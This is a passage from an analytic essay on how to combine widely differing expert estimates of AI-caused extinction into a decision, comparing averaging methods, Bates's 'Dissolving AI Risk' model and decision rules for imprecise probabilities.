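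The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who were best at predicting what others in the tournament would say gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. But skill at predicting other people's answers is weak evidence of accuracy about the risks themselves, because the whole group may be mistaken.

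### Fitting the estimates to the worked case

Faster progress does matter for choosing between the LEAP experts' estimates. Anyone Todd persuades that AI will match the best humans by 2030 should give more weight to the experts' conditional 10% for 2100 than to their overall 5%. Similarly, the tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100 when the organisers asked them to assume that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

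The estimates still need to be converted into probabilities of extinction. The LEAP experts' overall figure of 5% equals the break-even probability, but it covers the death of a tenth of humanity, while the loss of 19 in the worked case is for extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 18% of their median for mass death, and the AI experts' was 25%. If those proportions still hold, the LEAP experts' 5% corresponds to an extinction risk of about 1%, their 10% under rapid progress to about 2%, and the AI models' 12.3% to between 2% and 3%. All of these are below the break-even point. The conversion is crude because it applies one group's ratio to another group's answers four years later. It also gives no weight to a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves the rest alive. Including such disasters, or disempowerment, requires a new loss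 and a new break-even probability for the wider event.

The last mismatch is that the *p* in the break-even formula is the probability of catastrophe if society accepts the risk, whereas most published estimates also cover futures in which governments step in and decline it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of astronomers who put the chance of an asteroid impact near zero because they expect to deflect the asteroid. Nobody should use that estimate as a reason to cancel the deflection. Similarly, of the six concerned participants in the 2023 study who lowered their estimates of AI risk, three did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the danger. Using their lower estimates as a reason to pay less attention would undermine the grounds for those estimates.

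Because of this mismatch, the unconditional estimates are probably too low for testing a verdict that the risk is acceptable, though nobody has measured by how much. Even without a correction, the estimates closest to the worked case, for extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, run from the sceptics' 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%. Accepting the risk is worth almost +1 at 0.12% and −3 at 20%, so the table contains estimates that support either verdict.

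## Reducing the range to a single probability

The break-even formula takes one probability, but the estimates closest to the worked case run from 0.12% to 20%. Using the formula therefore requires a *pooled estimate*, a single probability that combines the estimates of several people or models. The usual pooling methods give nearly the same result when the estimates are close together, but the estimates for AI are so far apart that the choice of method can determine whether the risk is judged acceptable.

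Bayesian decision theory gives the standard answer. The decision-maker gives each rival estimate a weight, which is her credence that it is the right one. The weights add up to 100%. She then multiplies each estimate by its weight and acts on the sum, which is the weighted mean. People who refuse to assign weights need a different decision rule.

In the worked case, accepting is worth 1 − 20*p*. With three rival estimates, its expected value is

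*w*₁(1 − 20*p*₁) + *w*₂(1 − 20*p*₂) + *w*₃(1 − 20*p*₃) = 1 − 20(*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃)

The last bracket contains only the weighted mean of the estimates. Their spread doesn't affect the result because each extra percentage point of risk subtracts the same 0.2, whether the risk rises from 1% to 2% or from 59% to 60%.

This holds for a single now-or-never choice, and only if the payoffs are the same whichever estimate is right. Someone who thinks AI may become extremely powerful, for example, could expect both the risk and the benefits to be larger if it does. She would then have to work out the value of accepting the risk under each estimate and average those values, rather than average the probabilities.

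### Three views of the risk

Suppose a decision-maker takes seriously three estimates of the risk that AI causes extinction by 2100. She puts 60% weight on a risk of 0.5%, 30% on a risk of 5%, and 10% on a risk of 60%.

| Risk of extinction by 2100 | Weight | Contribution to the mean | Value of accepting at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60% | 0.3 points | +0.9 |
| 5% | 30% | 1.5 points | 0 |
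| 60% | 10% | 6 points | −11 |
| Weighted mean: 7.8% | 100% | 7.8 points | −0.56 |

The mean is above the 5% break-even probability, so she should decline. Two other common summaries of the same beliefs are below 5% and would seem to justify accepting. The weighted median, which is the middle estimate when she orders them by size and counts their weights, is 0.5%. The weighted geometric mean of the odds, explained below, is about 1.8%. She could honestly report any of the three as her pooled estimate.

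The 60% view has 10% of the weight but contributes about three quarters of the mean. If she keeps the other two views in proportion, so that they average 2%, the verdict changes once the 60% view's weight falls to about 5%. Replacing the optimists' 0.5% with zero would lower the mean only to 7.5%.

The minority view decides the outcome because a 10% credence in a 60% risk is already a 6% risk, which exceeds the break-even probability even if the other two views imply perfect safety. Someone who still wants to accept the risk has to argue that 10% is too much weight, that 60% is too high, or that extinction is less than 19 times as bad as success is good. Switching to a different average doesn't address any of these points.

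### The case for the mean

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016), a handbook chapter, reviews three ways of combining probabilities. Linear pooling averages them, with or without weights. Geometric pooling takes their geometric average, and multiplicative pooling multiplies them together. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey from Cambridge, assesses such methods partly by the epistemic and practical goals they might meet. That approach is sensible here because the methods suit different questions.

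The mean of the probabilities is right when exactly one of the rival models is correct and nobody knows which. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it on this ground and adds that probabilities must be consistent with one another. In its example, three experts assess three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the probabilities gives each event one third. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to 97.5% instead of 100%.

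One reader replied that the three results could be scaled up to total 100%. The essay's author objected that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anybody had asked about the other two. This defect matters for AI risk, because one survey may ask about extinction as a whole and another may divide it by cause.

The mean has its own weakness, which another reader illustrated with a lottery. Nine people say the chance of winning is 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, and anyone who believed it would spend all their money on tickets. A third reader replied with a case that has the same numbers. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine say 1 in 100 million, based on the length of the sequence and the size of a typical virus. The tenth says 1 in 10, having looked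 up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid.

The tenth person is a fool in one case and the only one worth listening to in the other, but the ten numbers alone don't show which case is which. The mistake in the lottery case is to weight everyone equally. Anyone who knows how lotteries work should give the tenth person a weight of practically zero, and then taking the mean does no harm. For AI, nobody has the equivalent of the lottery's published odds, so the argument has to be about the weights.

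The mean can also go wrong when each estimate rests on separate evidence. Suppose that everybody starts at 50%, and two experts independently find evidence that favours "no" by 3 to 1, which brings each of them down to 25%. Their combined evidence favours "no" by 9 to 1, so the right answer is 10%, lower than either expert's figure. If the starting point had been 10% and both experts had moved up to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. Multiplicative pooling is meant for cases like these, but it isn't much use for published catastrophe estimates, because the forecasters have mostly read the same arguments.

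### What the median answers

If the median is below the break-even probability of 5%, at least half the weight is on estimates below 5%, so a vote among the views would favour accepting the risk. That may be a reasonable way for a committee to settle a dispute, and one eccentric member can't move the result far.

But a vote ignores how much is at stake for each side. In the three-view example, the median stays at 0.5% whether the highest estimate is 6% or 99%. The median also jumps from 0.5% to 5% if the weight on the lowest view falls from 60% to 49% and the middle view gains the difference.

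This matters because most of the group estimates collected earlier, including those of the LEAP experts, are medians. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had a median of 3% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, which is below the break-even probability, but a quarter of them gave 12% or more. The published quartiles imply a mean of at least 3.8%, and the mean would pass 5% if the most worried quarter averaged about 17%. Putting a group's median into the break-even formula shows what a middling member of the group should do, so a reader who gives every member's view equal weight needs the mean instead.

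### The case for the geometric mean of the odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. To pool two estimates, a forecaster multiplies their odds together, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability. For 1% and 10% this gives about 3.2%, compared with an ordinary average of 5.5%. For three estimates she takes the cube root, and so on. If the estimates have unequal weights that sum to 1, she raises each one's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, without taking a root.

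Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. On about 850 Metaculus questions with known answers, it had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean (lower is better). It also beat both in a study in which 1,300 forecasters answered 69 geopolitical questions.

Its defenders explain this by saying that extreme estimates often carry more information. If an outsider says 10%, the combined estimate should depend on whether a well-informed insider says 0.1% or 0.01%, but the mean is about 5% either way. The geometric mean of the odds is about 1% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* tested the idea with a simulation in which every expert watches the same events unfold but stops at a different, unknown time. Experts who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities. In this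 simulation, the geometric mean of the odds did better than the mean.

There are two reasons not to rely on this record here. First, the geometric mean usually produces a more extreme answer than the mean, and the crowds in these tests had a history of underconfidence, so any method that pushed their answers towards 0 or 100% would have scored better. Second, an estimate close to zero is not always the informed one. The essay gives the example of 20 coin flips, where one expert gives every possible sequence the same tiny probability and another gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert is claiming to know something special about the coin. Whether 0.1% or 60% is the surprising claim about AI depends on the starting point, which the two sides in the 2023 study disagreed about.

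The geometric mean also gives the decision-maker the same estimate whether she pools the views before or after updating on new evidence, as long as the views agree on how strong that evidence is. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Suppose a warning sign appears, and all three views in the example agree that it is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Every view's odds double, and so do the pooled odds, which raises the estimate from 1.8% to about 3.5%.

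The mean passes this test if the weights are updated along with the views. Updating the original 7.8% gives 14.5%, while updating each view and then averaging with the old weights gives 11%. The warning sign was more likely on the 60% view than on the others, so the weight on that view should rise from 10% to almost 15%. Averaging the updated views with the new weights also gives 14.5%. The geometric mean passes with fixed weights only because it ignores which view made the evidence most likely.

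Estimates near zero cause more practical trouble. In October 2024, six members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, estimated the probability that AI would cause more than a million deaths in some single year of the next ten. They answered 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group pooled these with the geometric mean of the odds and got 9.7%. The median is 13% and the mean is 17.3%. If the person who said 1% had said 0.01% instead, the mean would barely have changed, but the geometric mean would have fallen by half, to 4.8%. An answer of exactly zero, which some people in the 2022 tournament gave, makes the geometric mean zero unless someone else answers 100%.

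It is better to choose between the mean and the geometric mean by the kind of estimates being combined than by whether the result is for forecasting or making decisions. A credence shouldn't depend on what its owner plans to do with it, and a well-designed scoring rule rewards the same credence as a fair bet. Estimates from six colleagues who have shared their information and each weighed all of it are good candidates for the geometric mean. Models that contradict one another call for the mean, and some people who otherwise use the geometric mean use the mean there.

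Each published catastrophe estimate comes from somebody who has presumably weighed several possibilities already, which favours the geometric mean. But the lasting disagreement in the 2023 study looks more like a choice between models, so the arithmetic mean is the safer default for testing a verdict that the risk is acceptable.

### "Dissolving" the risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) is the best-known attempt to show that the mean exaggerates AI risk. The essay is based on a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in the subject. It won a third prize in a 2023 contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, but Schukraft cautions that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

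Bates, who has a background in health economics, took the structure of his model from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The model breaks the path to catastrophe into steps, each conditional on the earlier ones and on somebody having invented artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). An "aligned" system is one whose goals match its makers' intentions.

| Step | Average answer |
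|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
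| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six steps (product) | 18.7% |

When the survey asked directly for the overall probability, the average answer was 23.2%, reasonably close to the product.

Bates then borrowed a method from a 2018 paper on why humans have seen no sign of aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six questions, and multiplied the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of the odds was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline figure.

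The results bunch near zero because no later answer can make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise that figure. Bates argues that people miss this because they expect high and low answers to cancel out.

Bates called means misleading because an average can describe a situation nobody is in. He borrowed the example of a God who flips a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is 5 billion, but finding no aliens would be no surprise, because the coin may have landed tails. Bates thinks AI risk is likewise probably low in the actual world, with a small chance that it is terrifying. He wants funders to find out which is true and to prepare separately for each possibility.

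That is good advice for planning research, but it doesn't support using 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. The average in the alien example is a number of civilisations, when the question is whether any exist, whereas the AI case already averages probabilities. If a coin flip decided whether the risk was 3% or 33%, the probability of catastrophe before anyone saw the coin would be 18%. The essay's own results rule out 1.6% in the same way, since a 5% chance of being in a world with a risk of at least 50% contributes at least 2.5 percentage points by itself.

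Critics also objected to treating the six answers as independent. Suppose an optimist gives every step 10% and a pessimist gives every step 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and about 94%, which average 47%. If a computer picks one of their two answers at random for each step, the average falls to 2.6%, because nearly every run includes several of the optimist's answers. But the two probably disagree because they have different pictures of AI, so somebody who learned that the optimist was wrong about the first three steps would stop trusting her about the next three.

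Bates accepts that his method is very sensitive to such correlations. We can measure the effect with his data by comparing the result from the shuffled answers with the result when each respondent's six answers stay together.

| | Mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shuffled between respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Shuffling lowers the mean by a little under half. The choice of average changes the result by a factor of six or more, so the headline figure depends much more on the use of the geometric mean than on the chain of steps. It also depends heavily on a few very low answers. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raises the geometric mean of the shuffled results from 1.6% to about 7%.

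The figures in the table are for existential catastrophe with no end date, so they don't match the worked case exactly. Taken at face value, both means are above 5% and both geometric means are below it. The third step of the chain lowers all the figures by excluding cases in which somebody deliberately gives an AI a catastrophic task. Bates excluded these cases because the contest the estimate was first written for covered only AI that is out of control. A decision about whether to accept the risk should include them, since they would also kill people.

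Even if Bates is right that the world is probably a low-risk one, that wouldn't make a one-off gamble acceptable. In the three-view example, 90% of the weight is on risks no higher than the break-even probability. The 60% chance of the safest view adds 0.54 to the value of accepting and the middle view adds nothing, but the 10% chance of the most dangerous view subtracts 1.1. A gambler who could play many times might accept the bad cases for the sake of the good ones, but extinction would rule out playing again.

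### What the single number leaves out

Two people can both report a risk of 7.8% and hold very different beliefs. One may be uncertain among the three views described above, while the other is sure that the true chance is 7.8%. In a now-or-never choice, both should decline.

The two people respond differently to new evidence. Suppose a safety test produces an alarming result that is three times as likely if the 60% view is right as if either of the other views is. The first person's estimate rises from 7.8% to 16.5%. A reassuring result of the same strength would instead lower it to 4.1%, enough to reverse her verdict. The second person stays at 7.8% in both cases, because she gives no weight to the views the test is about. Someone who hears only "7.8%" can't tell which of them would change her mind, or whether waiting for the test could be worthwhile.

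The first person's single probability also doesn't show how confident she is in the weights behind it. She may have given the most dangerous view a weight of 10% after careful study, or because 10% seemed a suitably small round number. If she would have been just as comfortable with 3% or 15%, her mean could as easily have been 3.7% or 10.7%, which fall on opposite sides of the break-even probability. If she published the weights next to the pooled estimate, other people could at least see that the verdict depends on that 10% and ask her where she got it.

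## Deciding with a range of probabilities

Someone who can't say whether the most dangerous of three views deserves a weight of 3%, 10% or 15% might keep all three weights and look for a way to decide without averaging them. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for doing this. The rules often contradict one another, so she has to choose a rule instead of a single number.

### Why someone might refuse to weight the estimates

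In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described bets in which people behave as if they had no single probability in mind. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho recount the simplest one in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2025). Two urns each hold 100 balls, all green or red. The player knows that the first has 50 of each colour but doesn't know the mix in the second. Most people prefer to bet on the first.

A three-colour version shows why no single probability can explain such choices. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) describes an urn with 90 balls, where 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would also rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if the probability of black is below one third, while the second makes sense only if it is above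 one third.

These people are choosing the bets whose odds they know. This shows that many of us treat unknown odds differently from known ones, but not that we are right to do so. A player who saw the arithmetic might well decide she had made a mistake.

The philosophical case for using a range is that the evidence can be too thin to support a single number. Elga (2010) illustrates this well in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, although he ends up rejecting the argument. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? We have no relevant statistics and see no obvious symmetries, so 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the problem is thin evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same point when they complain that AI extinction has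 no reference class.

DiGiovanni argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that a precise credence is often arbitrary. A person may study a question for a long time, find many considerations on each side, and still see no reason to prefer one way of weighing them to several others. DiGiovanni thinks that this person may then suspend judgement, which differs from thinking the two sides equally likely in how a little more evidence should affect them. If an open letter calling for an AI pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, someone who was exactly balanced about pausing should now lean towards it, but the extra signatures don't help someone who had no idea how to weigh the arguments.

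The obvious objection is that she could give every estimate the same weight. DiGiovanni replies that "the same weight" has no single meaning, and borrows an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one unit. Half the cubes have sides shorter than half a unit if every length is equally likely, but only a quarter do if every face area is equally likely.

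Catastrophe estimates have the same problem. Those closest to the worked case range from 0.12% to 20%. The average is about 10% if every percentage point in that range gets equal weight, but about 3.9% if every doubling of the risk does. Since the break-even probability is 5%, the first "neutral" weighting implies declining the risk and the second implies accepting it.

Another objection is that precise forecasts have a good record, since superforecasters do much better than chance on geopolitical questions that seem just as hard to judge. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has shown that this skill carries over to the distant future. That reply is fair for extinction by 2100, because no one has a scored record on anything like it. It's a weaker defence of very wide ranges, because a forecaster who can't tell 3% from 4% can still have good reason to dismiss 60%.

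The benefit of refusing to weight the probabilities is less clear when a decision has to be made anyway. A person who accepts the risk has acted as if it were below 5%, whatever she says about her beliefs. DiGiovanni answers that the choice needn't reveal a hidden estimate, because a person can choose on other grounds. She might decline the gamble because most people haven't consented to it, which was Haggstrom's objection, and still have no view on whether its expected value is positive.

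### Five rules and three ranges

An *imprecise probability* represents a belief with a set of probabilities instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* warns that the lowest and highest values in the set summarize the belief but leave out some of it. In the worked case this summary is nearly enough, because the expected value of accepting, 1 − 20*p*, falls in a straight line as *p* rises, and the expected value of declining is always 0.

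| Probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 | Best expected value of accepting | Worst expected value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 60% | +0.9 | −11 |
| 0.5% to 8% | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| 0.5% to 4% | +0.9 | +0.2 |

The widest range is the earlier three-view example with its weights removed.

The **maximality** rule permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. It requires accepting the risk only if 1 − 20*p* is above zero for every *p*. The ranges 0.5% to 60% and 0.5% to 8% both include probabilities above and below 5%, where 1 − 20*p* equals zero, so the rule permits either choice. It requires accepting for the range 0.5% to 4%, which is entirely below 5%.

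The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed **E-admissibility**, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one probability in the set. He added further conditions that depend on a person's values. Mogensen calls the basic version the liberal rule. With only two options, it gives the same answers as maximality here.

The two rules can differ once there is a third option. Suppose a government could run a half-sized AI programme with half the gain, half the loss and a further fixed loss of 0.1, making it worth 0.4 − 10*p*. E-admissibility forbids this compromise because it is not the best choice at any probability. Full acceptance is better below 5%, and declining is better from 5% up. Maximality permits the compromise because neither of those options beats it across the whole range of 0.5% to 60%.

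**The worst-case rule** values each option at its lowest expected value anywhere in the range of probabilities, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its standard form in 1989. Bariletto and colleagues compare it to a game against a malignant Nature that moves second. Accepting the risk scores −11, −0.6 and +0.2 for the three ranges, and declining scores 0, so the rule favours accepting only for the range of 0.5% to 4%.

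**Hurwicz's rule.** Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, suggested mixing the two extremes. If α is the weight on the worst case, the value of an option is

α × worst expected value + (1 − α) × best expected value

If the estimates of the risk range from 0.5% to 60%, accepting it comes out ahead only if α is below 0.9/11.9, or about 7.6%. For a range of 0.5% to 8%, α must be below 60%, and for 0.5% to 4%, accepting comes out ahead whatever α is. The rule is flexible, but someone who refused to weight the estimates because weights are arbitrary now has to justify their choice of α.

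**Minimax regret** picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice available. The answer depends on what "best" means. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, compare each option with the best choice in hindsight. Accepting has a regret of 19 if catastrophe follows, and declining has a regret of 1 if the AI would have been safe. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected regret is 19*p* for accepting and 1 − *p* for declining. Halpern and Leung take the highest expected regret for each option over the whole set of probabilities. For 0.5% to 8%, these are 1.52 for accepting and 0.995 for declining, so the rule picks declining.

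Minimax regret can also treat each probability as a scenario and measure how far an option falls short of the better choice at that probability. This adapts a method, described in Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022), that RAND Corporation researchers developed for policy problems such as climate change. At 8%, accepting is 0.6 worse than declining. At 0.5%, declining is 0.9 worse than accepting. Declining now has the larger maximum regret, so the rule favors accepting. In the worked case, this version always agrees with Hurwicz's rule at α = 50%, and with putting the middle of the range, here 4.25%, into the break-even formula. So anyone who says that "minimax regret" supports accepting a risk of 0.5% to 8% needs to specify which version they mean.

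| Rule | 0.5% to 60% | 0.5% to 8% | 0.5% to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Either | Either | Accept |
| E-admissibility | Either | Either | Accept |
| Worst-case | Decline | Decline | Accept |
| Hurwicz | Accept if α is below 7.6% | Accept if α is below 60% | Accept |
| Regret, compared with hindsight | Decline | Decline | Accept |
| Regret, compared at each probability | Decline | Accept | Accept |

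In this case, the rules all lead to acceptance only when the whole range lies below the break-even probability of 5%. If any part of the range lies above 5%, maximality no longer requires acceptance and the worst-case rule requires refusal. When the whole range is below 5%, averaging the estimates also leads to acceptance, whatever the weights, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest estimate. Someone who can defend a range of 0.5% to 4% therefore doesn't need to settle which rule is right, or whether to use a range at all. Likewise, when the whole range is above 5%, every rule and every weighted average leads to refusal.

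Agreement among all the rules is a demanding standard, though, and nobody has to meet it. Someone with good reasons for one rule can follow that rule alone.

### Passing up a sure gain

Elga thinks that perfectly rational people never have imprecise probabilities, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on them. He imagines offering someone two bets on rain, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. She knows in advance that she will get both offers and that her beliefs about the weather won't change in between. Taking both bets guarantees her $5.

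Suppose her probability of rain is the range 10% to 80%. Taken alone, Bet A is worth taking if the probability is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. Her range includes probabilities above 60% and probabilities below 40%, so maximality and E-admissibility allow her to refuse A and then refuse B. She would then get nothing, when taking both bets would have guaranteed her $5. Nobody with a single probability would refuse both, since no number is both above 60% and below 40%.

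Elga considers several repairs. One is to bet as if the true probability were 45%, the middle of the range. She would then value a ticket that pays $100 for rain at exactly $45, and Elga finds it strange that evidence too vague to fix a probability should fix an exact price. Another is to require her to take Bet B if she has refused Bet A. But she cares only about money, and Bet B offers the same money whether or not she was offered Bet A first, so Elga doesn't see how a past refusal could change what it is rational to do now.

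Elga (2012), *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, later conceded that the worst-case rule avoids this problem, because a person who follows it and looks ahead will take both bets. She can see that if she refuses A, she will also refuse B, which on its own has a worst expected value of −$7.50, and so end with nothing. If she takes A, she will also take B to guarantee the $5. But the worst-case rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning relevant information, which is awkward in a rule for managing a technology that people are still testing.

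Defenders of maximality have other replies. As Mogensen notes, they can deny that a series of choices must be rational if each choice in it is. The person knows from the start that both bets are coming, so she can compare whole plans, and "refuse both" is worse than "take both" at every probability in her range. Roberts (2013) argues in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that Elga's argument fails if imprecise credences are a kind of vagueness, like the vagueness of "tall". Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga hasn't established everything his argument needs.

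Comparing whole plans is common sense in Elga's case, and it removes most of the sting.

Elga's problem requires at least two bets, so it doesn't arise in a single decision about whether to accept the risk. It still matters for a regulator who licenses one AI system after another and judges each separately, because she could make a series of choices that no single estimate of the risk would support.

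### When either choice is permissible

Mogensen shows how permissive maximality can be. He compares two charities. One saves a child's life for about $4,500 by distributing bed nets against malaria, and the other spends an average of $7,500 on granting a sick child's wish. Saving lives may raise or lower the future population, which may speed up or slow down technology and so may change the risk of human extinction. By one of Bostrom's estimates, cutting that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Such side effects therefore far outweigh the direct benefit, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad overall. If a reasonable set of probabilities includes some on which the wish charity does more good, maximality permits giving to either.

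Mogensen claims only that the rule might be correct. Many readers have concluded that a rule with this result must be wrong. Almost any disputed policy has some plausible probability supporting each side, and so do personal decisions such as whether to have children. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post that shares the title of Elga's article, avoids a related conclusion by accepting Elga's argument and rejecting imprecise probabilities.

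DiGiovanni blames the goal rather than the decision rule, maximality. Maximality doesn't permit wandering blindly into a road, because no plausible probability makes that safer than staying on the pavement. It gives no verdict when someone pursues the extraordinarily ambitious goal of maximising everyone's welfare over all of time. This is a reasonable defence in the charity case, but it doesn't help much with AI. In the worked case, maximality gives no verdict because informed people disagree about one probability for this century, without any long chain of side effects.

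Critics also complain that a single outlying estimate can override any amount of agreement. If the range runs from 0.5% to 5.01%, accepting is worth between +0.9 and −0.002, and maximality permits either choice. If the top falls by 0.02 percentage points to 4.99%, a change far smaller than anyone could justify, the rule requires accepting. But if the top falls from 60% to 6%, the rule still permits either choice.

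One defence is that the set contains only probabilities that the evidence gives no reason to rank. Any less plausible ones shouldn't have been included, so there are no "outliers" to ignore. That is consistent, but it requires a sharp line between the probabilities that belong in the set and those that don't. DiGiovanni accepts that the line is vague, and that someone who reports a range starting at 0.45 might as well have said 0.42. He still considers a range less arbitrary than a single number. He may be right about the belief, but if the line is near 5%, the decision can depend entirely on exactly where it is drawn.

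"Permissible" is also easy to misread. If the range is 0.5% to 60%, maximality permits both accepting the risk and declining it, so a supporter and an opponent of AI development can each truthfully say that it permits their choice. Neither has an argument from expected value, so each needs another reason for that choice.

### Who chooses the estimates in the set

The worst-case rule gives a single extreme estimate even more influence. If estimates range from 0.12% to 20%, the worst expected value of accepting the risk is −3. Adding Yampolskiy's 99% lowers it to −18.8, and adding a hundred low estimates doesn't raise it. Choosing which estimates to include therefore in effect decides whether to accept the risk.

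Mogensen and Thorstad picture the set as a committee whose members each hold one probability. They object that, for each option, the worst-case rule uses only one member's probability and Hurwicz's rule only two, however many moderate members disagree. Mogensen also thinks such pessimism may be rationally permissible but surely isn't required.

There is no agreed test for membership of the committee. One proposal is that a person's range should cover every chance her evidence leaves open. The philosopher James Joyce found a counterexample, which Mogensen retells. Someone draws a coin with a black side and a grey side from an urn. For every coin in the urn that favours grey by some amount, another favours black by the same amount. The drawn coin's chance of landing grey could be almost anything, yet the right credence that it will land grey is clearly 50%.

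The proposal would also give very poor guidance for decisions about AI. An engineer who couldn't tell whether a finished system had a fatal flaw would have to use the full range of probabilities from 0 to 100%, even if she had good reason to think a flaw unlikely. Under the worst-case rule, she would then have to decline almost any system anyone could build.

Bariletto and colleagues explain that in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, a larger set of probabilities may reflect less information or a more cautious person. Two people who have read the same studies could therefore use different sets without either making a mistake. That is acceptable for private choices, but a government that used the rule would have to say how much of its range came from evidence and how much from caution. It would also have to justify the top of the range.

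A softer version of the worst-case rule lets unlikely estimates count for less. It adds a penalty to the expected value at each probability, and the penalty grows as the probability moves away from a reference estimate. If the reference is 3%, the penalty on the 60% estimate would have to be more than 11 to keep that estimate from forcing a refusal. For an 8% estimate, a penalty of more than 0.6 would be enough. The method can produce a verdict once somebody has specified the penalties, but the penalties determine how much each estimate counts, much as weights would have.

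Fixing the value of declining at zero also favours declining under the worst-case rule, because it treats declining as certain. If refusing AI might leave humanity exposed to some other danger, declining could be worth −1 on the most pessimistic view. With a catastrophe risk of 0.5% to 8% and the value of accepting unchanged, accepting is worth −0.6 at worst, so the rule now favours accepting. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore consider the worst case for both options.

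### Between a single number and a bare range

Several proposals keep the range but add information about which parts deserve more trust. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin suggested in 1982 that people rate the reliability of each probability and apply the worst-case rule only to those that are reliable enough. Brian Hill and Richard Bradley have developed a related idea in which a person holds a series of ranges, one inside another, and is more confident in the wider ones. The higher the stakes, the more confidence she needs, and so the wider the range she should use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already reports confidence separately from likelihood, using five levels of confidence.

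Suppose a person has some confidence that the risk is between 0.5% and 4%, more that it is between 0.5% and 8%, and a great deal that it is between 0.5% and 60%. Under the worst-case rule, she should accept the risk if she uses the narrowest range and decline it if she uses either of the others. To choose a range, she needs to decide how much confidence a decision about extinction requires. The stakes are extremely high, which favours the widest range. She should set that requirement before looking at the ranges, for the same reason that she should set the payoffs before looking at the estimates.

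Halpern and Leung attach a weight to each probability, mainly so that people can learn from evidence. The usual method updates every probability in the set separately, so it can fail to reflect how well each one fits the evidence. They imagine a robot that has dropped 1,000 cupcakes and broken either one or ten of them. A passer-by reports that the first 990 are fine. This is much more likely if only one cupcake is broken, but the usual method keeps both possibilities in the set and favors neither.

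The three-view example has the same problem. Even a reassuring safety test leaves the range at 0.5% to 60% if it bears only on which view is right. In Halpern and Leung's method, each view starts with a weight of 1 and loses weight when it predicts the evidence badly. The rule multiplies each view's expected regret by its weight, then favors the option whose highest weighted regret is lower. Suppose that each of several independent tests gives a result three times as likely on the two safer views as on the 60% view. After two such results, the rule still favors declining, because the weighted regret is 1.27 for accepting and 0.995 for declining. After three, it narrowly favors accepting, at 0.95 against 0.995. To use this method for AI, people would need tests whose results the rival views predict differently, and they would have to agree on those predictions.

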